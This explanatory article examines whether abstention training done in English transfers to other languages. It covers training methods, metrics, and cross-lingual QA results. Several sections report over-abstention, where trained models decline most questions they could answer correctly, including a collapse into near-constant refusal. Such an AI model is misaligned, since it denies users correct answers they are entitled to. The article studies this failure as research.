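# Does training a language model in English to say "I don't know" carry over to other languages?

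## What it would mean for abstention to transfer between languages

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and answer questions in dozens of languages. When a model lacks the fact needed to answer a question, it tends to give a fluent but wrong answer anyway, which researchers call a hallucination. One remedy is abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", because its answer would probably be wrong or because no answer exists. Developers can train a model to abstain, typically by giving it questions it gets wrong with "I don't know" as the reply to imitate. Most of those questions are in English, but users also ask questions in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Vietnamese.

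Cross-lingual transfer is a model's tendency to apply in one language what it learned in another. Here, it would mean that a model trained in English to say "I don't know" also does so in other languages. In the strict version, zero-shot transfer, the training includes no examples of the task in the second language.

### Declining to answer, and on what grounds

Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer, whether because something is wrong with the query, the model lacks the knowledge, or a reply would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright and covers only questions that have no definite answer as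 posed.

The narrower usage is better for discussing transfer, because whether a model should abstain can depend on the language, while whether it should refuse a harmful request does not. A request for help with a poisoning is as harmful in Bengali as in English, so a model should refuse it in both. But it should decline a question about a minor poet's birthplace only if it would get the answer wrong, and it may get it right in one language and wrong in the other.

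Abstention covers both unknown questions, which have an answer the model doesn't know, and unanswerable questions, which have no answer. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, give the example of asking when Google released ChatGPT, which is unanswerable because OpenAI released it. They also write questions about people and things that don't exist. Kirichenko and colleagues include questions with a missing detail, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given.

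An unanswerable question stays unanswerable in translation, so here too the right decision is the same in English and Bengali. The model may still fail to reach it, since spotting the false premise about ChatGPT takes knowledge that the model may be able to retrieve in only one language. With unknown questions, the right decision itself can differ between languages. Good results on false premises are therefore weak evidence about unknown facts, which are common. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models on a bank of obscure facts and found that 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown to each model in each language.

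### Why a model can know a fact in English and miss it in Bengali

Saying that a model knows a fact means that it answers correctly when asked. Its knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines this boundary in more than one way. Under a strict definition, the model knows a fact only if it answers correctly under every wording of the question. Under a loose one, a single successful wording is enough, because it shows that the fact is in the model's parameters. If a translation counts as another wording, a fact the model can give in English but not in Bengali is known under the loose definition but not the strict one. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model should abstain whenever the answer it would give the user is wrong, regardless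 of what its parameters contain. By that criterion, the model should say "I don't know" to the Bengali question.

Models often answer the same question less accurately in other languages than in English. In *Better To Ask in English?*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) asked several models the same 200 questions, mostly about India, in English and 19 Indic languages. A larger model graded the factual accuracy of the replies from 1 to 5. Gemma-2-9B scored 3.69 in English and 2.69 in Bengali, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.35 and 1.95.

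Exposure partly explains why a model can recall a fact in one language but not in another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, within each language, a model is more likely to recall facts that appear more often in its training text. That text contains much more English (a high-resource language) than Bengali (a low-resource one). But exposure can't fully explain the gap, because a model could in principle use a fact learned from English text in any language it reads.

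In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined where factual recall fails across languages. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages, not including Bengali, and decoded its intermediate layers into words to see how the answer developed. When the model correctly names Thailand's main religion in Japanese, for example, the English word "Buddhism" tends to appear in the middle layers, and the Japanese word overtakes it only at the very end. In 78.3% of the errors, the English answer never appeared. In the other 21.7%, it appeared but the model failed to convert it into the target language. The model often had the vocabulary it needed, since it translated 56.1% of the answer words correctly when asked directly, but it was correct only 21.3% of the time when it had to recall the fact. Adding two fixed vectors to the model's activations raised recall by 19 percentage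 points on average, even though the vectors supply no new facts.

According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), a model hardly ever recalls a fact about an entity consistently across languages if it fails to match the entity's names in those languages.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, did include Bengali, in a set of multiple-choice questions that exist in parallel in twelve languages. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 54.2% correctly in the nine high-resource languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, where guessing would give 25%. It got only 5.3% of the facts right in all twelve. They conclude that the trouble is less missing knowledge than unreliable access to it, which fits the result with the added vectors. For abstention this is an awkward diagnosis. If a model's sense of having an answer arises at the English-centred middle stage,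 it could be strong for a fact that never makes it out in Bengali.

Models can also answer a question correctly in a smaller language but fail in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of Rashed Al Shashai, whom several models correctly place in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Larger models score higher overall, but *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) still found noticeable variation between languages in several models with more than 20 billion parameters.

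### The phrase, the rule and the sense of knowing

"Abstention transfers" could mean at least three things, and a model might manage one without the others.

The easiest thing to transfer is the phrase itself. From English examples, a model may learn that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply and begin to use it, or its Bengali equivalent, in Bengali. But it may not do so on the right questions. Even within English, a model can abstain on the wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a hard puzzle dataset, where it should have abstained on most questions, it abstained on 100% of them.

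It would be more useful to transfer a rule of answering only when confident enough. In a simple version, the developer takes the probability *p* that the model assigns to its own answer, tests thresholds on questions with known answers, and keeps the threshold *p\** that causes the fewest mistakes, counting both right answers that fall below it and wrong answers that clear it. The model then abstains whenever *p* < *p\**. A model trained to say "I don't know" would have to learn a similar rule without anyone writing it down. The rule could carry over to Bengali and still work badly, because it depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If a confidence of 0.8 means 80% right in English but 50% right in Bengali, the same threshold lets through far more wrong answers in Bengali. At worst, the confidence score carries no information. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages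 via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that Aya-13B stated the same confidence for almost every question in low-resource languages.

To abstain correctly in Bengali, a model needs an internal signal that is high for questions it would get right in Bengali and low for the rest. Neither the phrase "I don't know" nor the rule for when to say it provides this signal. The model may already have it, in which case English training only needs to connect the signal to the phrase. Xiao and colleagues argue that models do have such signals in several languages and underuse them in their replies, though they base this claim on a comparison involving false premises rather than unknown facts.

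### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every question put to a model that can abstain ends in one of four ways. Call A the number of right answers and C the number of wrong ones. Call B the number of abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly, and D the number of abstentions on questions it would have got wrong. The usual headline score, abstain accuracy, which Feng and colleagues define in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, is the share of good decisions:

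abstain accuracy = (A + D) / (A + B + C + D)

B counts the false abstentions. As a rate,

false abstention rate = B / (A + B)

which is the share of what the model knows that it withholds. Wen and colleagues list a similar quantity as an over-conservativeness score, but there human labels decide which questions deserve an answer. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers at all, rightly or wrongly:

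coverage = (A + C) / (A + B + C + D)

To tell B from D, a researcher needs to know what the model would have said if it had not abstained, and so must also run every question with the model required to answer.

Consider a hypothetical set of 100 questions, each written in both English and Bengali. A model can answer 70 of them correctly in English and 40 in Bengali, including 35 that it can answer in both. So it can answer 35 only in English, 5 only in Bengali, and 25 in neither. Suppose it also abstains perfectly in English, so that it answers those 70 questions, declines the other 30, and scores 100%.

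Suppose the model answers and abstains on exactly the same questions in Bengali as in English. It answers 70 questions and gets 35 of them wrong. It abstains on the other 30, 5 of which it would have got right. Its abstain accuracy counts the 35 correct answers and the 25 abstentions that avoided a wrong answer, so it is (35 + 25) / 100, or 60%. The table compares this with other ways the model could behave on the same Bengali questions.

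| Behaviour in Bengali | Right answers (A) | Wrong answers (C) | Right abstentions (D) | False abstentions (B) | Coverage | Abstain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Abstains on 30 at random (on average) | 28 | 42 | 18 | 12 | 70% | 46% |
| Copies its English decisions | 35 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 70% | 60% |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0% | 60% |
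| Goes by what it knows in Bengali | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% |

The model that copies its English decisions makes 40 mistakes in Bengali, all of which were correct decisions in English. Its abstention transferred perfectly, in the sense that it didn't change, but half of its Bengali answers are false. A researcher who marked the Bengali test with the English labels would have given it full marks, so the labels for that test have to come from forced answers in Bengali. Even these labels are somewhat unreliable. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that answers vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages.

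The model that copies and the model that never answers both score 60%, but the first gives 35 wrong answers per hundred questions, while the second withholds all 40 correct answers it could have given. Effective reliability, another common score, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions, and it is zero for both models. Coverage (70% against 0%) and the false abstention rate (12.5% against 100%) do distinguish them. Wen and colleagues warn that no single metric captures everything, and recommend reporting several together.

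Abstain accuracy in Bengali can rise after English training even if the model can't tell which Bengali questions it can answer. A model that used to answer everything gains 20 points in Bengali by copying English, and the same 20 points by abstaining on every question. Abstaining on every question also scores higher the fewer questions a model can answer correctly. In this example, it would score 30% in English, 60% in Bengali, and 90% in a language where the model could answer only ten questions correctly.

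Confidence scores need a measure of their own. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, in the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 should be correct. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the *n* predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *k*, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions *n*ₖ in its bin:

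ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. If the model gives 100 Bengali answers at confidence 0.8 and 50 are right, they all fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.3, the difference between the confidence of 0.8 and the accuracy of 0.5.

But a model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model with 30% accuracy that reports 30% confidence on every item, which has an ECE near zero. In the example above, a confidence of 0.4 on every Bengali question would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would make the model answer everything or nothing, for an abstain accuracy of 40% or 60%. Abstaining by threshold needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, and recalibration that keeps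 the scores in the same order cannot improve their ranking.

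## How models are trained in English to say "I don't know"

Developers teach models to abstain in three main ways. They fine-tune a model on questions answered with "I don't know", train it on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, or let it write its own replies and reward the good ones. All three usually need a record of which questions the model gets wrong. In the experiments below, that record comes from English questions, so it shows what the model can and can't answer in English.

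### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced refusal-aware instruction tuning. The original model first answers every training question once, and a script compares its answers with the reference answers. Questions the model gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, the training target for every question is the correct answer, followed by a query about whether the model is sure and the words "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. In a variant, one of 16 stock phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", replaces the answer to each uncertain question. The model then trains on this data in the usual way, predicting each target word by word.

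The questions, reference answers and stock phrases are all in English, and the sorting also depends on what the model recalls in English. If the model recalls a fact in English but not in Bengali, the question goes into the certain set and training encourages the model to answer it. Nothing in the data marks the Bengali version as a question to decline.

Zhang and colleagues tested three early open models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-13B trained with the stock phrases answered 44% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right, which means it got 38% of all the questions right and 6% wrong. A copy with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and got 66.5% right and 33.5% wrong. The abstaining model tended to answer questions that the original model was more likely to get right. Before any fine-tuning, the original had scored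 78.5% on those questions, compared with 41.5% overall.

To test whether models also say "I don't know" on topics outside their training data, Zhang and colleagues held out 16 of ParaRel's 31 topics. On those topics, LLaMA-13B answered 30.2% of the questions, and 76.1% of its answers were right. They also trained models on a mix of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval, using average precision, a score that is high when a model's more confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. LLaMA-13B scored 80.4, compared with 75.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, while the two smaller models gained less than two points. On three collections of unanswerable questions, including some about invented animals, the models declined to answer between 87% and 99% of the time, but a model that declined every question would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues call abstention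 a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks, though all the tasks they tested were in English.

Later results are less encouraging. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a common version of the method to Llama-3.1-8B, using Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, and then tested the model on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The original model answered 81.7% of these correctly. The trained model answered 10.3% correctly and declined 87.8%, so at least 69.5% of all the questions were ones that the original model got right and the trained model declined. The trained model did say "I don't know" to a new kind of question, but most of its judgement about when to say it did not carry over.

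Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers is labeled "unsure". This version had the higher average precision in eight of twelve comparisons. It would suit languages that lack large sets of questions with answers, if consistent answers in those languages also tend to be right.

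### Preferring an answer or an abstention

Fine-tuning shows the model one target per question. Preference optimization shows it two replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, applied it to Llama-2-7b-chat with questions from TriviaQA, an English quiz dataset. Their procedure runs as follows:

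1. The model answers each question ten times, and a script looks for the reference answer in each reply.
2. A question counts as known only if all ten replies are right.
3. On half of the data, fine-tuning teaches the model to give one of its own correct answers to known questions and a fixed English sentence of abstention to unknown ones.
4. The fine-tuned model answers the other half of the questions several times, and the researchers pair up replies. For a known question, a right answer beats the abstention. For an unknown question, the abstention beats a wrong answer.
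5. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The table gives the results as shares of all test questions. The last column shows the combined score on Natural Questions, which the training did not include.

| Method | Right answers | Right abstentions | Combined | Combined, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
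| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |

Fine-tuning alone made the model too cautious. It declined 43% of the questions that counted as known, and these made up 19.2% of all questions. DPO recovered most of the lost answers. The scoring favours abstention, though, because a question the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, and declining it counts as a right decision.

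On Natural Questions the order reverses, and fine-tuning beats DPO. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DPO encouraging the model to answer more often. They classed only 25% of those questions as known to the model, against 45% on TriviaQA, so answering more often did more harm there. A model is in a similar position in a low-resource language, where it also has less knowledge.

The training labels record which questions a particular model can answer, so they may not suit another model. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on labels made by testing Mistral-7B, the combined score on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0%, and with labels from Baichuan2-7B it fell to 61.9%. Those sets marked more questions as unknown, and Llama-2 learned to decline too often. Translating the English training set into Bengali and keeping its labels would probably cause the opposite error, because the labels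 would mark as known many questions that the model gets wrong in Bengali and train it to answer them.

Preference training can also fail to generalize to other datasets. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of this kind from Natural Questions, and the trained model declined 43.2% of that dataset's test questions. On TriviaQA, it declined only 1.7%, down from 17.0% for the original model, and its wrong answers rose from 33.3% to 56.6%.

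### Rewarding the model's own replies

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and a program scores them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to the same question and compares the reward *rᵢ* of each reply with those of the others:

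advantage of reply *i* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. A simpler reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer would score all eight replies the same, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

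Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. With search results in the prompt, its wrong answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without search results, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across four datasets, while its right answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%.

This method doesn't require anyone to write target replies, but the questions, the prompt and the scoring are still in English. Gao and colleagues, for instance, detect abstentions by searching the reply for phrases such as "I don't know". If the search finds none, a second model checks the reply against the reference answer. This scoring would probably miss an abstention written in Bengali and count it as a wrong answer.

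Rewards can also be based on the dataset's labels rather than on what the model knows. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about dates, with a text to consult. One example asks who Anna Karina's husband was in 1966–67, though she divorced in 1965. Responding "No Answer" earns 1 point if the question is unanswerable and 0 otherwise. These labels remain correct when the questions are translated, but labels marking which answers a model doesn't know may not. Reinforcement learning identified 20% more of the unanswerable questions than fine-tuning alone, though Zhou and colleagues found signs of overconfidence after both kinds of training.

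### The confidence threshold behind a reward

Any such set of rewards implies a confidence threshold. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention *r* and a wrong answer *w*, and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. On average, answering earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Answering therefore pays when

*p* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *r*

*p*(1 − *w*) > *r* − *w*

*p* > (*r* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

With *w* = −1 and *r* = 0, as in TruthRL, the threshold is 0.5.

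*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test designers choose the threshold *t* first and state it in the instructions. "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *w* = −*t*/(1 − *t*) and *r* = 0, the formula gives a threshold of *t*. For a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept *w* at −1 and varied *r*. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option medical exam questions with "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. The table adds the threshold each reward implies.

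| Reward for abstaining (*r*) | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

The first row makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, which earns as much as abstaining. In the last row, Qwen still answers 58% of the questions and gets about 82% of those right, well above the threshold. Granite answers none, although it would have earned more by answering any group of questions on which it was right more than 65% of the time. Either it couldn't identify such a group or the training made it abstain more than it should have. The test set had only about 100 questions, so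 gaps of a few points mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be noise.

A reward can only reinforce replies that the model produces. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and its abstention rate was 0% after reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.25. To make it abstain sometimes, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of exam questions. Reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5 then produced 39% abstention, 35% right answers and 26% wrong ones. When they instead used that target for the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, it ended with fewer right answers (21.3%) and more wrong ones (33.7%). They attribute this to the larger share of "I don't know" replies after fine-tuning, about 60%. Reinforcement learning in Bengali would have the same problem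 if the model never abstained in Bengali.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain to the difficulty of each question. It calculates *p̂*, the share of correct answers among the replies in a group that attempt one, and adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of abstaining. This adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt is wrong to −1 when every attempt is right. The method beat the plain +1/0/−1 reward on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, measured by a score that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions. The lead is small, and Pan and colleagues ran each training only once.

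### How training collapses into constant abstention

Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstentions have a positive advantage. Gao and colleagues found that such groups can dominate training before the model has learned to find the right answers, which they call the "abstention trap". In one setting, with 64 questions per batch, the +1/0/−1 reward led Llama-3.1-8B to abstain on every question. Every reply in a group then earned the same reward, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped.

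The KARL training method changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. It samples eight replies to each question. If at least one is right, a right answer gets +1, and a wrong answer or an abstention gets −1. If none is right, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. For the first half of training, half of the questions use a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that a group of replies with no right answer does not shift the model toward answering or abstaining. In the second half, all questions use the adaptive reward.

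This reward also implies a threshold, but it varies with the other replies in the group. Suppose that the seven other replies all attempt an answer, each with a chance *p* of being right. An eighth attempt gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1, and an abstention gets 2(1 − *p*)⁷ − 1. Answering has the higher average reward when *p* > (1 − *p*)⁷, which is true above about *p* = 0.2, so KARL's raw rewards encourage the model to answer some questions that it usually gets wrong. The threshold rises when fewer of the other replies attempt an answer.

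The table compares the methods when each is used to train Llama-3.1-8B on English questions from Natural Questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Method | Natural Questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 54.9 / 5.2 / 39.9 |
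| Reward of +1/0/−1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

A model trained with KARL gives more right answers than one trained with the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones, as KARL's lower threshold would suggest. The training also carries over to the science questions with little loss, so poor transfer within English is not inevitable. But KARL needs difficult training questions. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. English questions that are easy for a strong model would therefore teach it very little about abstaining in any language.

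Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, traced the collapse in more detail. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. They also tested it on 500 other questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, so that signal had caused the model to decline questions it could answer.

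In their explanation, all questions share a single switch that determines whether the model answers. The model answers with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the logistic function and *v* is a learned number. Every reward-driven update to *v* includes the factor σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect includes the same factor and so weakens too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

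GRPO can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. If a group contains only one answer among many abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that the learned threshold then moves to 0.5, whatever threshold was intended. A penalty of 4.5 points, which should produce a threshold of 0.82, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

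A collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, which is more likely in a language the model knows less well. In the earlier example of a model that can answer 70% of a set of questions in English and 40% in Bengali, answering everything under the +1/0/−1 reward earns 0.4 points per question in English and loses 0.2 in Bengali. Only training on the Bengali questions would therefore risk a collapse. If all languages also share the switch, training in English could make the model abstain in Bengali without teaching it which Bengali questions to decline. Che and colleagues worked only with English questions, so this is conjecture.

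### The same threshold in another language

Suppose a model has learned in English to answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and it does the same in Bengali. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. On some group of Bengali questions, the model's confidence is 0.8, so it answers, but it is right only 40% of the time. If its confidence were accurate, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per answer. It actually averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than abstaining.

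The threshold needed in Bengali depends on how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy there. If accuracy were always 20 points below confidence, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.7. If accuracy were always half of confidence, the model would be right only 50% of the time even when fully confident, so no threshold would make answering better than abstaining. When confidence is instead lower than accuracy, the model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

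Confidence can fail to carry over even between two English datasets. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above τ. Small reinforcement-learning runs, with 504 questions each, brought no consistent gains. A separate selector worked better. It reads a question and the model's proposed answer, estimates the chance that the answer is right, and withholds the answer unless the estimate is above τ. The researchers calibrated both the selector's estimates and the original model's own confidence on the same 500 TriviaQA questions. On new TriviaQA questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, using the selector gave answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of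 those answers were wrong. Using the original model's confidence gave answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong.

Terven and colleagues changed only the source of the questions, keeping the same language and model. Without recalibration, the selector scored below zero on Natural Questions, worse than a system that never answers. Under this scoring, a negative result at a given threshold means the answers let through were right less often than the threshold requires.

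Che and colleagues propose a training method that would make such errors easier to correct. During training, their model answers every question and reports a confidence *c*. It earns 2 points for a right answer, plus 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term rewards accurate confidence. If the model were scored on that term alone, it could gain points on hard questions by answering worse and reporting low confidence, so the first term has to outweigh it. A confidence threshold determines whether the model answers only once it is in use. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered between 78% and 81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A developer could then recalibrate the reported confidence for Bengali without retraining the model, but would need Bengali questions with known answers.

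## Experiments that train in English and test in other languages

No published study appears to have tested this transfer directly, by training a model in English to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong, then asking it questions in other languages and comparing when it abstains with what it can answer in each one. Zhou and colleagues trained abstention only in English and list other languages as future work. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of experiment for safety refusals, comparing preference training on English alone with training on twelve languages.

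Two kinds of experiment come close to testing whether abstention carries over from English to other languages. Some researchers have trained models in English to say when a passage doesn't contain the answer, then tested them with the passage or the question in another language. Others have trained models on ordinary tasks in English and checked whether their confidence still matches their accuracy in other languages.

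### Training on English passages that lack the answer

Gorodissky, Sulem and Roth (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Extractive Question Answering with Unanswerable Questions*, used SQuAD 2.0, a set of English questions about Wikipedia passages. The model must copy the answer from the passage or reply that there is none. During training, both the question and the passage were in English. At test time, one of them was in another language, so a model might get an English question about a Thai passage or a Thai question about an English passage. The researchers did not test Thai questions about Thai passages, which is what a Thai reader would usually want, so the models always had some English to work with.

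The researchers built two test sets. miXQuAD covers twelve languages, including English. It combines 1,190 answerable questions from XQuAD, which human translators produced, with up to 882 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions about the same passages. When the passage is in English, the unanswerable questions have to be in the other language, so the researchers translated them with Google Translate. They then translated each question back and kept it only if the result was close in meaning to the original.

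MLQA-IDK covers seven languages. Its unanswerable questions are answerable ones with a name changed or a word replaced by its opposite. For example, one passage lists brands of growth hormone with their manufacturers, and the altered question is which company made the last brand that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these questions and found that 7% were faulty.

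The score for an answerable question is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. An unanswerable question scores 100 if the model declines and 0 if it answers, so the average score on these questions is the percentage declined. The table shows the results on miXQuAD with English questions, averaged over the twelve passage languages.

| Model after English training | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
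|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (168 million parameters) | 34.13 | 86.06 | 56.23 |
| XLM-R (279 million) | 45.52 | 76.18 | 58.57 |
| mDeBERTa (276 million) | 52.26 | 78.98 | 63.64 |
| mT5-large (1.2 billion) | 50.55 | 82.20 | 64.03 |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 50.65 | 59.02 | 53.36 |
| AYA-101 (13 billion) | 77.09 | 86.80 | 81.23 |

The overall scores overstate how well the weaker models do. Of the 2,072 questions, 882 are unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score 42.6, only about 14 points below mBERT. The same problem affects an older test, *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020), which has 10,000 questions in 26 languages. Only 67.6% have a short answer that people could find on the web, so a system that always declined would be right about a third of the time. The best system scored 52.3% in English, and in the lowest-resource language it beat a naive baseline by only 5.7 points.

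### Transferred skill or failure to read

The high scores on unanswerable questions have two possible explanations. The model may have learned in English to notice when an answer is missing, and now does so with Thai passages. Or it may say "no answer" whenever it can't match the question to anything in the passage, which would happen often if it reads Thai badly. Reading badly would also produce a low score on answerable questions, so the next table gives both scores for each passage language, with the answerable score first. All questions are in English.

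| Passage language | mT5-large | AYA-101 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.9 / 86.0 | 84.8 / 93.4 | 77.1 / 81.3 |
| Spanish | 66.3 / 81.4 | 81.2 / 88.1 | 67.7 / 38.7 |
| Romanian | 65.5 / 81.4 | 80.5 / 86.2 | 65.4 / 39.8 |
| German | 62.1 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 88.3 | 61.8 / 73.2 |
| Vietnamese | 52.9 / 78.9 | 75.1 / 84.4 | 65.9 / 52.0 |
| Turkish | 51.7 / 79.1 | 71.9 / 84.8 | 55.6 / 54.1 |
| Thai | 43.9 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 85.4 | 4.1 / 93.1 |
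| Chinese | 41.3 / 81.5 | 71.7 / 86.9 | 36.9 / 61.5 |
| Hindi | 38.0 / 84.4 | 79.3 / 85.5 | 6.8 / 76.1 |
| Greek | 36.9 / 82.0 | 76.7 / 85.8 | 57.1 / 48.6 |
| Russian | 35.3 / 86.2 | 72.6 / 87.3 | 56.8 / 43.9 |
| Arabic | 30.2 / 83.0 | 73.1 / 85.6 | 52.7 / 46.0 |

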